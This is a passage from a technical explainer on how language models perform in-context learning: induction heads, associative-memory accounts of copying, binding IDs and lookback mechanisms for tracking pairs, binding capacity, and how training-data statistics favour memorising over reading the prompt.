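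*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The number of induction heads depends on the model's other components. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models but only 4 in models with a separate copying module.

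The score measures attention and ignores what the head does with the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues therefore require a second property, copying, which means that the head's output raises the logit of the attended token. They give both scores for three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
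| Helps with translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When a text contains the same passage in several languages, the second head attends to the earlier foreign word whose translation should come next. The third head matches words by category. After "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which also names a month and an animal, and less to "grey bird". All three heads also show the usual induction attention pattern on repeated random tokens.

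### What Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the benefit of a long context grew suddenly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before that, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards, the difference stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump.

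The change also appeared in predictions of single words. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, Olsson and colleagues found that a model predicted repetitions of "The Dursleys" much better after the window than before it. As expected of a model that copies, it did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, and most of these models had seen the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues got stronger evidence from ablations, in which they removed heads one at a time from models with up to six layers. In the models without MLPs, almost all the benefit of a long context came from the induction heads. For small models with MLPs, they considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads produced most of the benefit. They did not ablate the larger models,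 so their argument there rested on timing, on examples such as the translation head, and on the similarity to small models.

Later ablations support a role for induction heads, but not always a dominant one. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that removing the single highest-scoring head significantly reduced copying in three small models, but had little or no clear effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. How much induction heads matter also depends on what is measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing these heads did the most to reduce the benefit of a long context, but that few-shot tasks relied more on another kind of head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) had already reported the same result for few-shot tasks.

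### Three memories that link things to themselves

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed that three associative memories are enough to build the circuit.

| Memory | What it links | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Position memory | Each position to the one before it | Position 4 to position 3 |
| Tag memory | Each token to its own "came before" tag | "Bob" to "Bob came before" |
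| Output memory | Each token to its own logit | "tall" to the logit for "tall" |

To write them as matrices, let p_t be the vector for position t, e_k the embedding of token k, and u_k the row for token k in the output layer. The previous-token head multiplies an embedding by a matrix R to make the tag R e_k. The induction head multiplies it by a matrix V to make the value V e_k. The memories are then sums of outer products, as in any linear associative memory:

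position memory = Σ p_t p_(t−1)ᵀ, for t = 2 to the last position

tag memory = Σ e_k (R e_k)ᵀ, for every token k

output memory = Σ u_k (V e_k)ᵀ, for every token k

R and V can be random. In high dimensions, a random matrix usually maps a vector to one nearly at right angles to it, so the model can add a tag to a position and keep the tag distinguishable from the token already there.

At the final "Bob", the induction head scores each position by multiplying e_Bobᵀ, the tag memory and the tag at that position. The tag at "tall" is R e_Bob, so only the memory's entry for "Bob" contributes much, and the score is about 1. The tag at "friendly" is R e_Alice, so the score is about 0. With larger weights, the softmax can put nearly all the attention on "tall". The output memory then turns V e_tall into u_tall, which raises the logit for "tall".

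These matrices store fixed pairs that each link a token to another form of itself, so no entry links "Bob" with "tall". One entry per token in each of the two token memories is therefore enough to handle every possible combination. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs 50,000 entries in each memory, while a table of all ordered pairs would need 2.5 billion.

The capacity limit for random pairs also doesn't apply to pairs of this kind. If R only rotates vectors, multiplying by Rᵀ reverses the rotation, so Rᵀ alone can serve as the tag memory. It turns each tag back into the original embedding. When all embeddings have length 1, each has a higher dot product with itself than with any different embedding, so the same matrix works for any number of tokens as long as their embeddings differ. Trained models seem to move towards a similar solution. Song and colleagues multiplied the matrix that writes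 the tags in their two-layer model by the matrix that matches them. At about the time the model learned to copy, the diagonal of the product began to stand out from the other entries, as it does in the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

### How training fills the memories

Bietti and colleagues also checked whether training produces these memories. They generated texts of 256 characters, drawn from a set of 65, in which most characters followed one another as often as they do in Shakespeare. But in each text, a few trigger characters were always followed by an output character chosen for that text alone. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one text and by "q" in the next.

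When every text had the same triggers, an ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted over 99% of the output characters after their first appearance. It predicted 95% when the triggers also varied between texts. A one-layer model predicted around 55%.

To see what each matrix learned, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model. They kept the embeddings and several other matrices at their random starting values and trained only the three memories and a linear layer that replaced the MLP. The linear layer could store how often each character usually follows another. For each pair that a memory should hold, they used a probe to check whether a lookup returned the right value.

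The model learned the frequencies before the induction head. Within the induction head's circuit, it learned the output memory first, then the tag memory, then the position memory. To investigate this order, Bietti and colleagues trained a version that scored only the predictable output characters, and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. The other two memories learned nothing while the output memory was frozen, but the output memory could learn its pairs by itself.

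This order makes sense because attention is spread almost evenly at the start of training, so the head passes on an average of all the characters in the text. After its first appearance, the right answer is always in that average, while any other character may not be. Over many texts, this difference is enough for training to link each character to its own logit. Predictions hardly improve yet, because the head still mixes the right character with all the rest. But paying more attention to the right position now lowers the loss, so gradient descent can begin to fill the tag memory and then the position memory. In a simplified case with one trigger, Bietti and colleagues showed that a single gradient step on each matrix, in this order, would produce the circuit.

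The probes gave similar results when the researchers trained all the parameters and restored the nonlinear MLP. With four heads in each layer, mostly one first-layer head attended to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the induction. In a large model, the three memories may therefore be spread over many matrices.

### Some tokens copy better than others

Trained models do not copy all tokens equally well, even though every token has an entry of the same strength in the formulas above. In Bietti and colleagues' model, the tag memory had weaker entries for capital letters, which were rarer as triggers than lowercase letters. The position memory had weaker entries for late positions, probably because the first occurrence of a trigger usually comes early in a text and the head only needs to find that one.

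In a two-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary text, induction also works to some extent for almost every token, but much better for some than for others. To measure its strength for a token, one can place a random pair A B among other random tokens, end the text with A, and record the model's log-odds for B. Shuffling everything before the final A usually separates the pair, and the resulting drop in the log-odds is the strength of induction. The results are averages over 256 texts for each of 10,000 tokens.

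The small size of the heads may be part of the explanation. Each head in this model has 32 dimensions to carry information from a residual stream of 256 (64 and 768 in the smallest GPT-2), so it must compress what it copies, and some tokens may come through less clearly than others. But induction should then vary more with the choice of B than with the choice of A, because the head has to pass on B precisely enough to identify it, while a rough version of A is enough for a match. In fact, it varies about equally with both. Induction also boosts tokens with output vectors close to B's, by roughly half as much as it boosts B.

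In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much the ideal circuit leaves out by replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with exact rules. A rule that always attends to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Including matches on the last two tokens raised this to about 75%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from something more complicated.

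### Do induction heads show that weights cannot hold pairs?

A model that uses induction heads to link A with B may still store such specific correspondences in its weights. Olsson and colleagues say that induction heads are "not memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics", but this describes what one kind of head does, not the whole model.

A model with an induction head can still store facts about particular tokens in its weights. In Bietti and colleagues' model, the linear layer stored which characters usually follow which, while the induction head handled the pairs that changed from text to text. The head itself can also store such facts. When all the training texts had the same triggers, it responded only to those and ignored other repeated characters. In Olsson and colleagues' large model, the translation head can locate the foreign word through attention, but if its translation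 has not yet appeared in the text, the model needs a stored link between the languages to produce it. The capacity experiments showed that models are not generally short of room for such facts.

Models develop induction heads because many useful pairs are context-bound, and memorising those pairs doesn't help. The heads can also copy fixed pairs that happen to be in the prompt, which weakens the training signal to memorise them. The gradient on the right token's logit is proportional in size to the gap between the token's predicted probability and 1. If copying has already raised that probability to 0.99, the gradient is about a hundredth of its size at a probability near zero.

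In one experiment, Bietti and colleagues chose the output characters according to their usual frequencies instead of at random, and the probes showed weaker output and tag memories. They suggest that the linear layer already predicted many of these characters, which left less for the induction head to learn.

Induction heads therefore show only that a model can use a pair from the prompt without storing it in its weights. To show that the weights cannot store the pair, researchers would need a model with enough parameters that still failed the no-context test after enough exposures to the pair.

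### What copying cannot deliver

An induction head can only copy what is already in the prompt. If the prompt says that A ranks above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C, but the prompt doesn't contain that answer for the head to copy. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested small transformers on this kind of problem, which psychologists call transitive inference.

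Two-layer attention-only models were trained to pick the higher-ranked of two images from a set of seven handwritten characters, ranked from A at the top to G at the bottom. The training questions only compared neighbours in the ranking, such as B and C. In the in-weights version, the ranking never changed and the prompt contained nothing useful. In the in-context version, every prompt had a new ranking and listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers.

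The in-weights models also learned more than a list of separate answers. They did better than chance on pairs that were not neighbours, and they improved as the distance between the two images' ranks grew. Their last layer arranged pairs roughly in order of this distance.

The in-context models did well on neighbouring pairs after a sudden improvement in training, but they did not make transitive inferences. They beat chance on more distant pairs only when one of the images was A or G, which takes no inference because A is always the higher of the two and G always the lower. Geerts and colleagues found previous-token heads in the models' first layer and induction heads in the second. They then removed all but two of the second-layer heads. One of the remaining heads seemed to pass on essential information, and accuracy depended on how strongly the other attended to the matching pair in the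 prompt.

The training questions never required a model to go beyond neighbours, so the result shows what the models tended to learn, not what they could learn. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in training, the in-context models learned to answer them too. The researchers also trained a model first to infer linear relationships between numbers from examples in the prompt. This model then made transitive inferences about the images, and they found no induction heads in it. Their explanation is that a linear model gives each item its own number, and the ordering of numbers is transitive.

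Large language models also do better on such questions when the order agrees with what they know. For example, ranking a whale as larger than a dolphin and a dolphin as larger than a goldfish is easier for them than the opposite ranking. Geerts and colleagues asked seven models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, where "larger than" can lead back to the start. Six of the seven did better with the line, and the advantage was greatest when the order contradicted ordinary knowledge or had no relation to it. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, so it is not clear whether the number line led the models to use a mechanism other than copying.

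## How does a model keep track of several pairs in one prompt?

An induction head can complete "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" because each trait comes directly after its name. In most sentences, the two parts of a pair are further apart. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the answer, "Ann", comes two words before the first "pie". A head that looks up "pie" and copies the next token would promote the full stop. Looking up "loves" doesn't help either, because it occurs in both clauses.

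The model therefore has to represent which items belong together, and researchers call this binding. Word order makes binding harder. Each word can attend only to itself and the words before it, so the vector at "Ann" can't contain "pie", which comes later.

### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same binding ID, an abstract tag that does not depend on the words themselves. In their main task, the prompt places Alice in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. By their account, the vectors at the k-th name and the k-th country are sums:

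vector at name k = f(name) + b(k)

vector at country k = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g represent the words, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of binding ID k. The halves can differ, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose binding ID matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta, with a form of activation patching. They first replaced the vectors at "France" with those at the first country of another prompt. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice, and its answer for Bob stayed the same. That shows where the information about the country sits, but it does not separate the tag from the word. A second experiment did:

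1. Using 500 samples, they averaged the difference between the vectors at the second country and those at the first. The countries varied at random, so they averaged out and left c(2) − c(1).
2. In a new prompt, they added this difference to the vectors at the first country and subtracted it at the second. This exchanged the two tags and left the countries in place.
3. They asked about each person and scored the answers against the pairing in the text.
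4. They did the same with the names' tags, and then with both sets of tags at once.

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Damage to the vectors alone would not easily explain that recovery. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

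The tags also carried over to other tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and put in differences measured on another task. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags and about 0.3 with none. It was 0.87 with tags from sentences that list all the names before all the countries, and 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes. The model can also reason with swapped tags. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b had to find a person's city and then that city's colour in a second list. Swapping one set of tags lowered its accuracy from 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people to between 0.24 and 0.28, but swapping both sets left it at 0.71 and 0.77.

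A model has trouble telling nearby tags apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs tags that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%. Almost any two tags far enough apart worked, including mixtures the model had never produced itself.

Researchers found binding IDs, tags that mark which items belong together, in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, though not in every task. When a prompt assigned letters to answer options, such as "A: Negative", the model tulu-13b seemed to store the letter and the option together at the end of the option, without a separate tag. A model may need more than one tag per item when a text gives several facts about each entity. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid in which one number identifies the entity and another the relation.

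### What the weights store and what the model computes

As with the induction circuit, the weights store a procedure, which here produces tags, attaches them to words and matches them later. The model assigns the tags again for each prompt, and the assignment exists only in its activations. The 500-sample average supports this division, because a vector averaged over many prompts would not work in a new one unless the model used much the same tags in both. The capitals task also needs a fixed pair from the weights, since the prompt links Alice to France but doesn't link France to Paris.

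Models can learn the procedure from scratch. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on prompts like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", each with a new pairing. When the training data were varied enough, swapping the tags switched the model's answer to the other trait in up to 100% of trials.

Tags seem to depend on the order in which pairs appear. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews evidence that models number groups of items as first, second and so on. Once a name has a tag, it can keep that tag even if its position changes. Feng and Steinhardt changed the positions at which attention registered the two names, so that the names in effect traded places, and the answers hardly changed. This result is compatible with order determining the tags, because the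 vectors they moved already had them.

### Following a tag back to the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses such order tags. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used only questions it answered correctly.

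The mechanism is called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that content. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and copies the content to the pointer's token.

The model answers a question in two lookbacks. In the first, it uses the tags for the character and the container to find the position of the right drink, and retrieves only the drink's order tag, for example "second drink". In the second, it uses this tag to find the same position again and retrieves the word "coffee".

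One experiment separates the two steps. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so its right answer is tea, which comes first. Prakash and colleagues saved the vector at the last position of the second story and patched it into the original:

- From a layer after 56, the answer became "tea". The vector already contained the word.
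- From a layer between 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector contained only "first drink", and in the original story that was beer.

The process spans much of the network. The tags for characters and containers were in place at layers 20 to 34 and had been copied to the drinks by layers 33 to 38. The order tag of the correct drink then remained at the last position until the model retrieved the word between layers 52 and 56.

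Some stories also stated that one character could see what the other did. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer when the patch came from layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In between, changing the answer required both patches. One would expect this if the sentence holds an address and the question holds a pointer, because changing only one of them breaks the match.

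An induction head also matches a stored tag, but it finds the tag using the repeated word itself, whereas a lookback can use an abstract reference, such as "second drink", that doesn't have to appear in the text. Prakash and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The stories had only two characters, so the results don't show whether order tags remain reliable in a long list.

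### Three ways to find the answer

They do not, according to Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In lists of up to 20 groups, they found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item:

- **Positional:** the model works out which group the question is about, such as the second, and retrieves the answer from that place in the list.
- **Lexical:** the model uses the word in the question to find the group that contains it. For "What does Ann love?", it looks for the item bound to "Ann".
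- **Reflexive:** the model uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense when the answer comes before the word in the question. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so a search for "tea" would not find "Tim". But the model can store a pointer to "Tim" at the first "tea". It then retrieves this pointer at the second "tea" and, at the last position, follows it back to "Tim".

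In an ordinary prompt all three lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to make them disagree. They patched the vector at the last position of one prompt into another:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
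| Answer | tea | pie |

The patched vector comes from a question about Ann, who loves pie and is in the second group of that prompt. If the vector carries a position, the model's answer to the original prompt should change to "jam". A lexical signal would give "ale", which is paired with Ann in the original prompt, and a reflexive pointer would give "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

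The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the vector might already contain the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", a word absent from the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier vector must have held a pointer with no matching target in the original prompt.

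Blocking attention in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, gave further evidence that the reflexive pointer has to come from the list, while the lexical signal can come directly from the word in the question. In a task that relied on reflexive pointers, accuracy fell to 6% when the word in the question could not attend to its earlier occurrence or the token after it. In a version where the lexical mechanism could work, accuracy stayed at 90% even when that word could not attend to any of the listed items.

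With 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model had only an approximate position to work from. The positional mechanism grew weaker in the middle as the list grew from 3 to 20 groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were most influential in the middle. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive one when it came first.

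The pattern held on two tasks in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In two of these models, it held on all ten tasks in the study.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict how the patched model would distribute its answers. Suppose the positional signal points to group p, the lexical signal to group l and the reflexive pointer to group r. The score for group i is

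score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ(p) can vary with position. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each of the other two signals raises a single group. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to part of the data and tested the formula on the rest. The results below are for Gemma-2-2b, on a task where each group names a person, a kind of music and an instrument. A similarity of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

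| Formula | Answer first in group | Answer last in group |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional one | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical one | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive one | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.49 |

A formula that always picks the exact position does worse than one that treats all groups alike, although the exact-position explanation had worked well for two or three groups. The 0.95 is a similarity between probabilities in patched runs, where the signals conflict, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of a model's answers in ordinary text.

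The positional signal becomes even less precise in long texts. When the researchers put unrelated sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

### Starting an answer and continuing it

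Many answers are longer than one token, and a model may use one mechanism to find the first token and another to find the rest. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, using series of five-number lists. Each series had its own matrix, which turned one list into the next. Each training text mixed pieces of several series, with a label before each piece. The labels changed from text to text, so each label and its series formed a context-bound pair.

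When a label returns, the model has to resume that label's series. It can predict the first value only from the label. For later values, it can also compare the value it has just seen with the earlier series to work out which one to continue.

A transformer with 2.4 million parameters learned to continue a series well before it could restart one. Its error on the first value stayed high for more than 10 million training examples and then fell abruptly. The researchers tested the trained model with misleading labels:

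- If the label belonged to another series in the text, the first prediction went wrong, but later ones were almost as good as before.
- If all the series had the same value at the point of return, that value no longer identified the right one. The label still did, yet the model's error on the second value was close to 1.0 instead of about 0.01.

So the model used the label for the first value and made little use of it afterwards. But late in training, a label that had not appeared before could still make the model treat an old series as a new one.

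Daniels and colleagues also cut connections from a trained model until only those needed for one prediction remained. Of 32,936 connections, 200 were enough to predict the first value fairly well and 40 to predict the second. The two sets shared none. The experiment used one arrangement of five series and no separate data to test the reduced networks, so the exact numbers matter less than the lack of overlap.

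Training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B showed a similar gap when given two examples of English to Spanish translation, marked only "X:" and "Y:". Performance on the second token of the translation improved gradually over training, but performance on the first token remained worse until it improved suddenly at around 50,000 steps. The gap disappeared with the labels "English:" and "Spanish:", whose meaning was already stored in the weights, so the model could start a translation before it could infer from the examples that it should translate.

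If a name splits into four tokens, a model that cannot find the name may still predict the last three once it has seen the first. Averaging over all four tokens would then overstate how well the model binds pairs.

### Where binding fails

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how recall declines as the number of pairs grows. Each prompt assigns a one-word task to each of K entities, and the model must then name the task of one of them. A model's capacity is the K at which its recall has fallen to the midpoint between its single-pair level and chance.

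Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs a model could handle grew roughly as its parameter count to the power 0.82. A model ten times larger would handle six to seven times as many pairs. The exponent is uncertain, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.25.

A coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters gave capacities from 3 to 24 pairs, the most it could measure. Size explained much less of the variation than in the finer test. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 rose from 3 pairs at half a billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 pairs for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. The finer test found no such difference after accounting for size, but only three of its models were trained with newer methods.

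A model's measured capacity depends on the test, so these figures don't represent a fixed number of slots. OPT-1.3B, for example, had a capacity of 10 in the coarse test and 38 in the fine one. A longer list also puts more text between a pair and the question, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the number of pairs. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results provide little evidence about the limits of the best models.

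Unrelated text after the list reduced recall as much as extra pairs did. With eight pairs, median recall in eight models fell from 0.54 to 0.20 when 256 tokens of filler came before the question. But filler also reduced recall of a single pair, typically by 0.14. Capacity fell by about half when measured against recall without filler, but hardly changed when measured against each model's single-pair recall with the same filler. Much of the damage may therefore come from a general difficulty in retrieving information from the list, rather than a reduced capacity for pairs.

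Ravulapalli and Chadha also checked whether errors were more common when the vectors for different entities overlapped, as one might expect from an associative memory. Once they accounted for a pair's position in the list, overlap did almost nothing to help predict errors. Recall was best for early pairs and did not improve again at the end of the list, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a U-shape. The filler before the question may have removed the advantage of the last pairs, but Ravulapalli and Chadha did not test this.

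A model that recalls single pairs well may still fail a task that needs all of them. Suppose a model recalls each of eight pairs 90% of the time. Its chance of recalling all eight is 43% if errors are independent, and could be anywhere from 20% to 90% if they are not.

A model that answers wrongly may still retain the right pair. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained a linear classifier to read the right task from the model's vector at the last position. They used eight pairs and looked only at questions the model had answered wrongly. Across 14 models, the classifier found the right task in about 32% of these cases, against 12.5% for random guessing. Its output changed with the question while the list stayed the same, so it was not just detecting which words were in the prompt.

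The researchers then pushed the model's vector towards the classifier's prediction, without supplying the right answer. With six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average. It also made some correct answers wrong, and in a separate test with a fixed intervention point, it helped models outside the Pythia family much less. So the model sometimes binds a pair correctly but fails to use it. For most wrong answers, however, the classifier didn't identify the right task either, so the pair may have been missing or stored in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

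*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes another case in which a model holds information but does not always use it. In Qwen3-32B, a classifier could read both a character's traits and the previous character's traits from the vectors at the character's description. The model used the previous character's traits to judge whether two neighbouring characters conflicted, but not to answer questions such as whether anyone in the story is tall. For those questions, it went back to the original description.

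Usually the model can go back, so the restriction does no harm. It becomes a problem when a sentence attaches two pairs to the same word. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the word "food" belongs with both verbs. The test adds a second sentence in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, and asks what Bob prepares. Several large models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, failed with only two pairs of this kind, and the open models scored close to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, but Bogdan and Lindsey could not say whether those models make better use of the second set of traits or avoid the problem some other way.

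## What in the training data decides between memorising and reading the prompt?

When a pair such as "France Paris" recurs in a training text, a model can lower its loss either by memorising the pair or by copying it from earlier in the text. Which method it learns depends largely on how often each one works in the training data and how quickly the model can learn each.

### Rare, repeated and variable items

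Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by training transformers on handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth without one. In most experiments a character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could always memorise. In sequences that the researchers call bursty, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy the label instead. (A second character appeared three times too. Otherwise the model could have just picked the most common label.)

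With more bursty sequences in training, the models got better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. This was only partly because each character appeared less often, since the model with 1,600 characters was much slower to memorise them even after the same number of exposures per character. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels, with only one used in any given sequence, and when the drawings of each character varied more. Variation makes it harder to match two drawings in a prompt, but it seems to hinder memorising even more.

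Every character was equally common in these experiments, and no model was good at both kinds of learning. Word frequencies in a language are far less even, with the tenth most common word appearing roughly a tenth as often as the most common one. When Chan and colleagues gave the characters this kind of distribution, a single model memorised the most common characters, but never the rare ones, and could also read the labels of new characters from the prompt.

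Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers followed by an MLP. Reddy proposes that the network learns the two solutions separately and at different speeds, and that both stop improving once the loss is close to zero. More characters and more variation slow down memorising, while extra copies in the prompt speed up in-context learning. With the word-like distribution, the network memorises the common characters early, but the many rare ones keep the loss high until an induction head forms, after which memorising stops.

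The outcome changes if copying sometimes fails. When some sequences did not contain the character being asked about, Reddy's network always ended up memorising, because only memorising let it answer every question. Chan and colleagues still got strong in-context learning when 10% of sequences were like this, but in some runs it weakened later in training.

A large vocabulary slows down in-context learning as well. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured how long transformers took to learn a recall task that an induction head can solve, and fitted a power law:

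training time = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (pairs in the prompt)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the time in-context learning takes to develop by 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs in the prompt multiplies it by 4.8. More items therefore favour in-context learning only if they slow memorising even more, as they seem to have done in the experiments with characters.

### How stored pairs hold back the induction head

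Musat and colleagues worked out how strongly one solution holds back the other. Their transformer has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. A prompt lists pairs and then repeats the first member of one of them. The researchers prove that if the attention and output weights start in a certain 28-dimensional space, training keeps them there. In an experiment that started from random weights, the model moved towards this space during training, and only four of the 28 directions grew much:

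- α makes the first head attend to the previous token.
- β makes the second head look for positions whose previous token matches the current one.
- γ makes the output layer promote the token that the second head has found.
- δ makes the output layer promote the current token's usual partner.

Together, α, β and γ form an induction head, while δ is an associative memory for fixed pairs. To check this, Musat and colleagues removed everything from the trained model except chosen directions:

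| Directions kept | Accuracy from the prompt | Accuracy from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| α, β | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| α, γ | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| β, γ | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The induction head fails if any of its three directions is missing. The table also shows that a model can memorise a pair and still usually fail to output it. When the prompt did not contain the stored partner, the whole model gave it only 22% of the time, although δ alone was almost perfect. Presumably the induction head found no match and promoted wrong tokens from the prompt.

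During training, δ grows first. It lowers the loss by itself, whereas α, β and γ are useful only together. Once δ is in place, it weakens the training signal for the other three, and two properties of the data determine by how much. The first, f_r, is the probability that a token is rare, which here means that training never shows the same one twice. The other, f_v, is the probability that a common token has a different partner in the prompt from its usual one, as when "Baker" follows "Alan" instead of "Turing". The theorem says that, on average over the data,

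gradient with stored partners ≈ (f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v) × gradient without them

where both gradients are for the induction head. Suppose f_r and f_v are both 0.1. The prompts then fall into three groups:

| Token in the question | Share of prompts | Answer from the stored partner |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.10 | none |
| Common, with an unusual partner | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | wrong |
| Common, with its usual partner | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | right |

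The model already predicts the right token in 81% of prompts, so the loss on these prompts is close to zero and they add almost nothing to the gradient. The other 19% add as much as before, so the induction head gets 19% of the gradient it would get without the stored partners.

The factor equals 1 − (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v), the share of prompts that the model cannot answer from stored partners. It is zero if every pair is fixed and common, so once a model has learned the pairs, training no longer pushes it to build an induction head. Only scored predictions count towards these shares, so a loss mask can change them without changing the text.

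Musat and colleagues used plain gradient descent, where a factor of 0.19 makes each step towards the induction head about a fifth as large. Most language models are trained with optimisers that rescale gradients, so for them the delay may not be proportional.

Repetition within a prompt has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large, because each copy adds the same signal and unrelated pairs add nothing on average. In the example above, three copies would raise the factor from 0.19 to 0.57.

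Both theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- Common tokens form fixed pairs that do not overlap, and all these pairs are statistically interchangeable.
- Rare tokens get new random embeddings in every sequence, so the weights cannot store anything about them.
- Pairs appear at random distances from one another.
- Embeddings are at right angles to one another.
- Training adjusts the product of each head's query and key matrices as a single matrix and leaves what the head writes unchanged.

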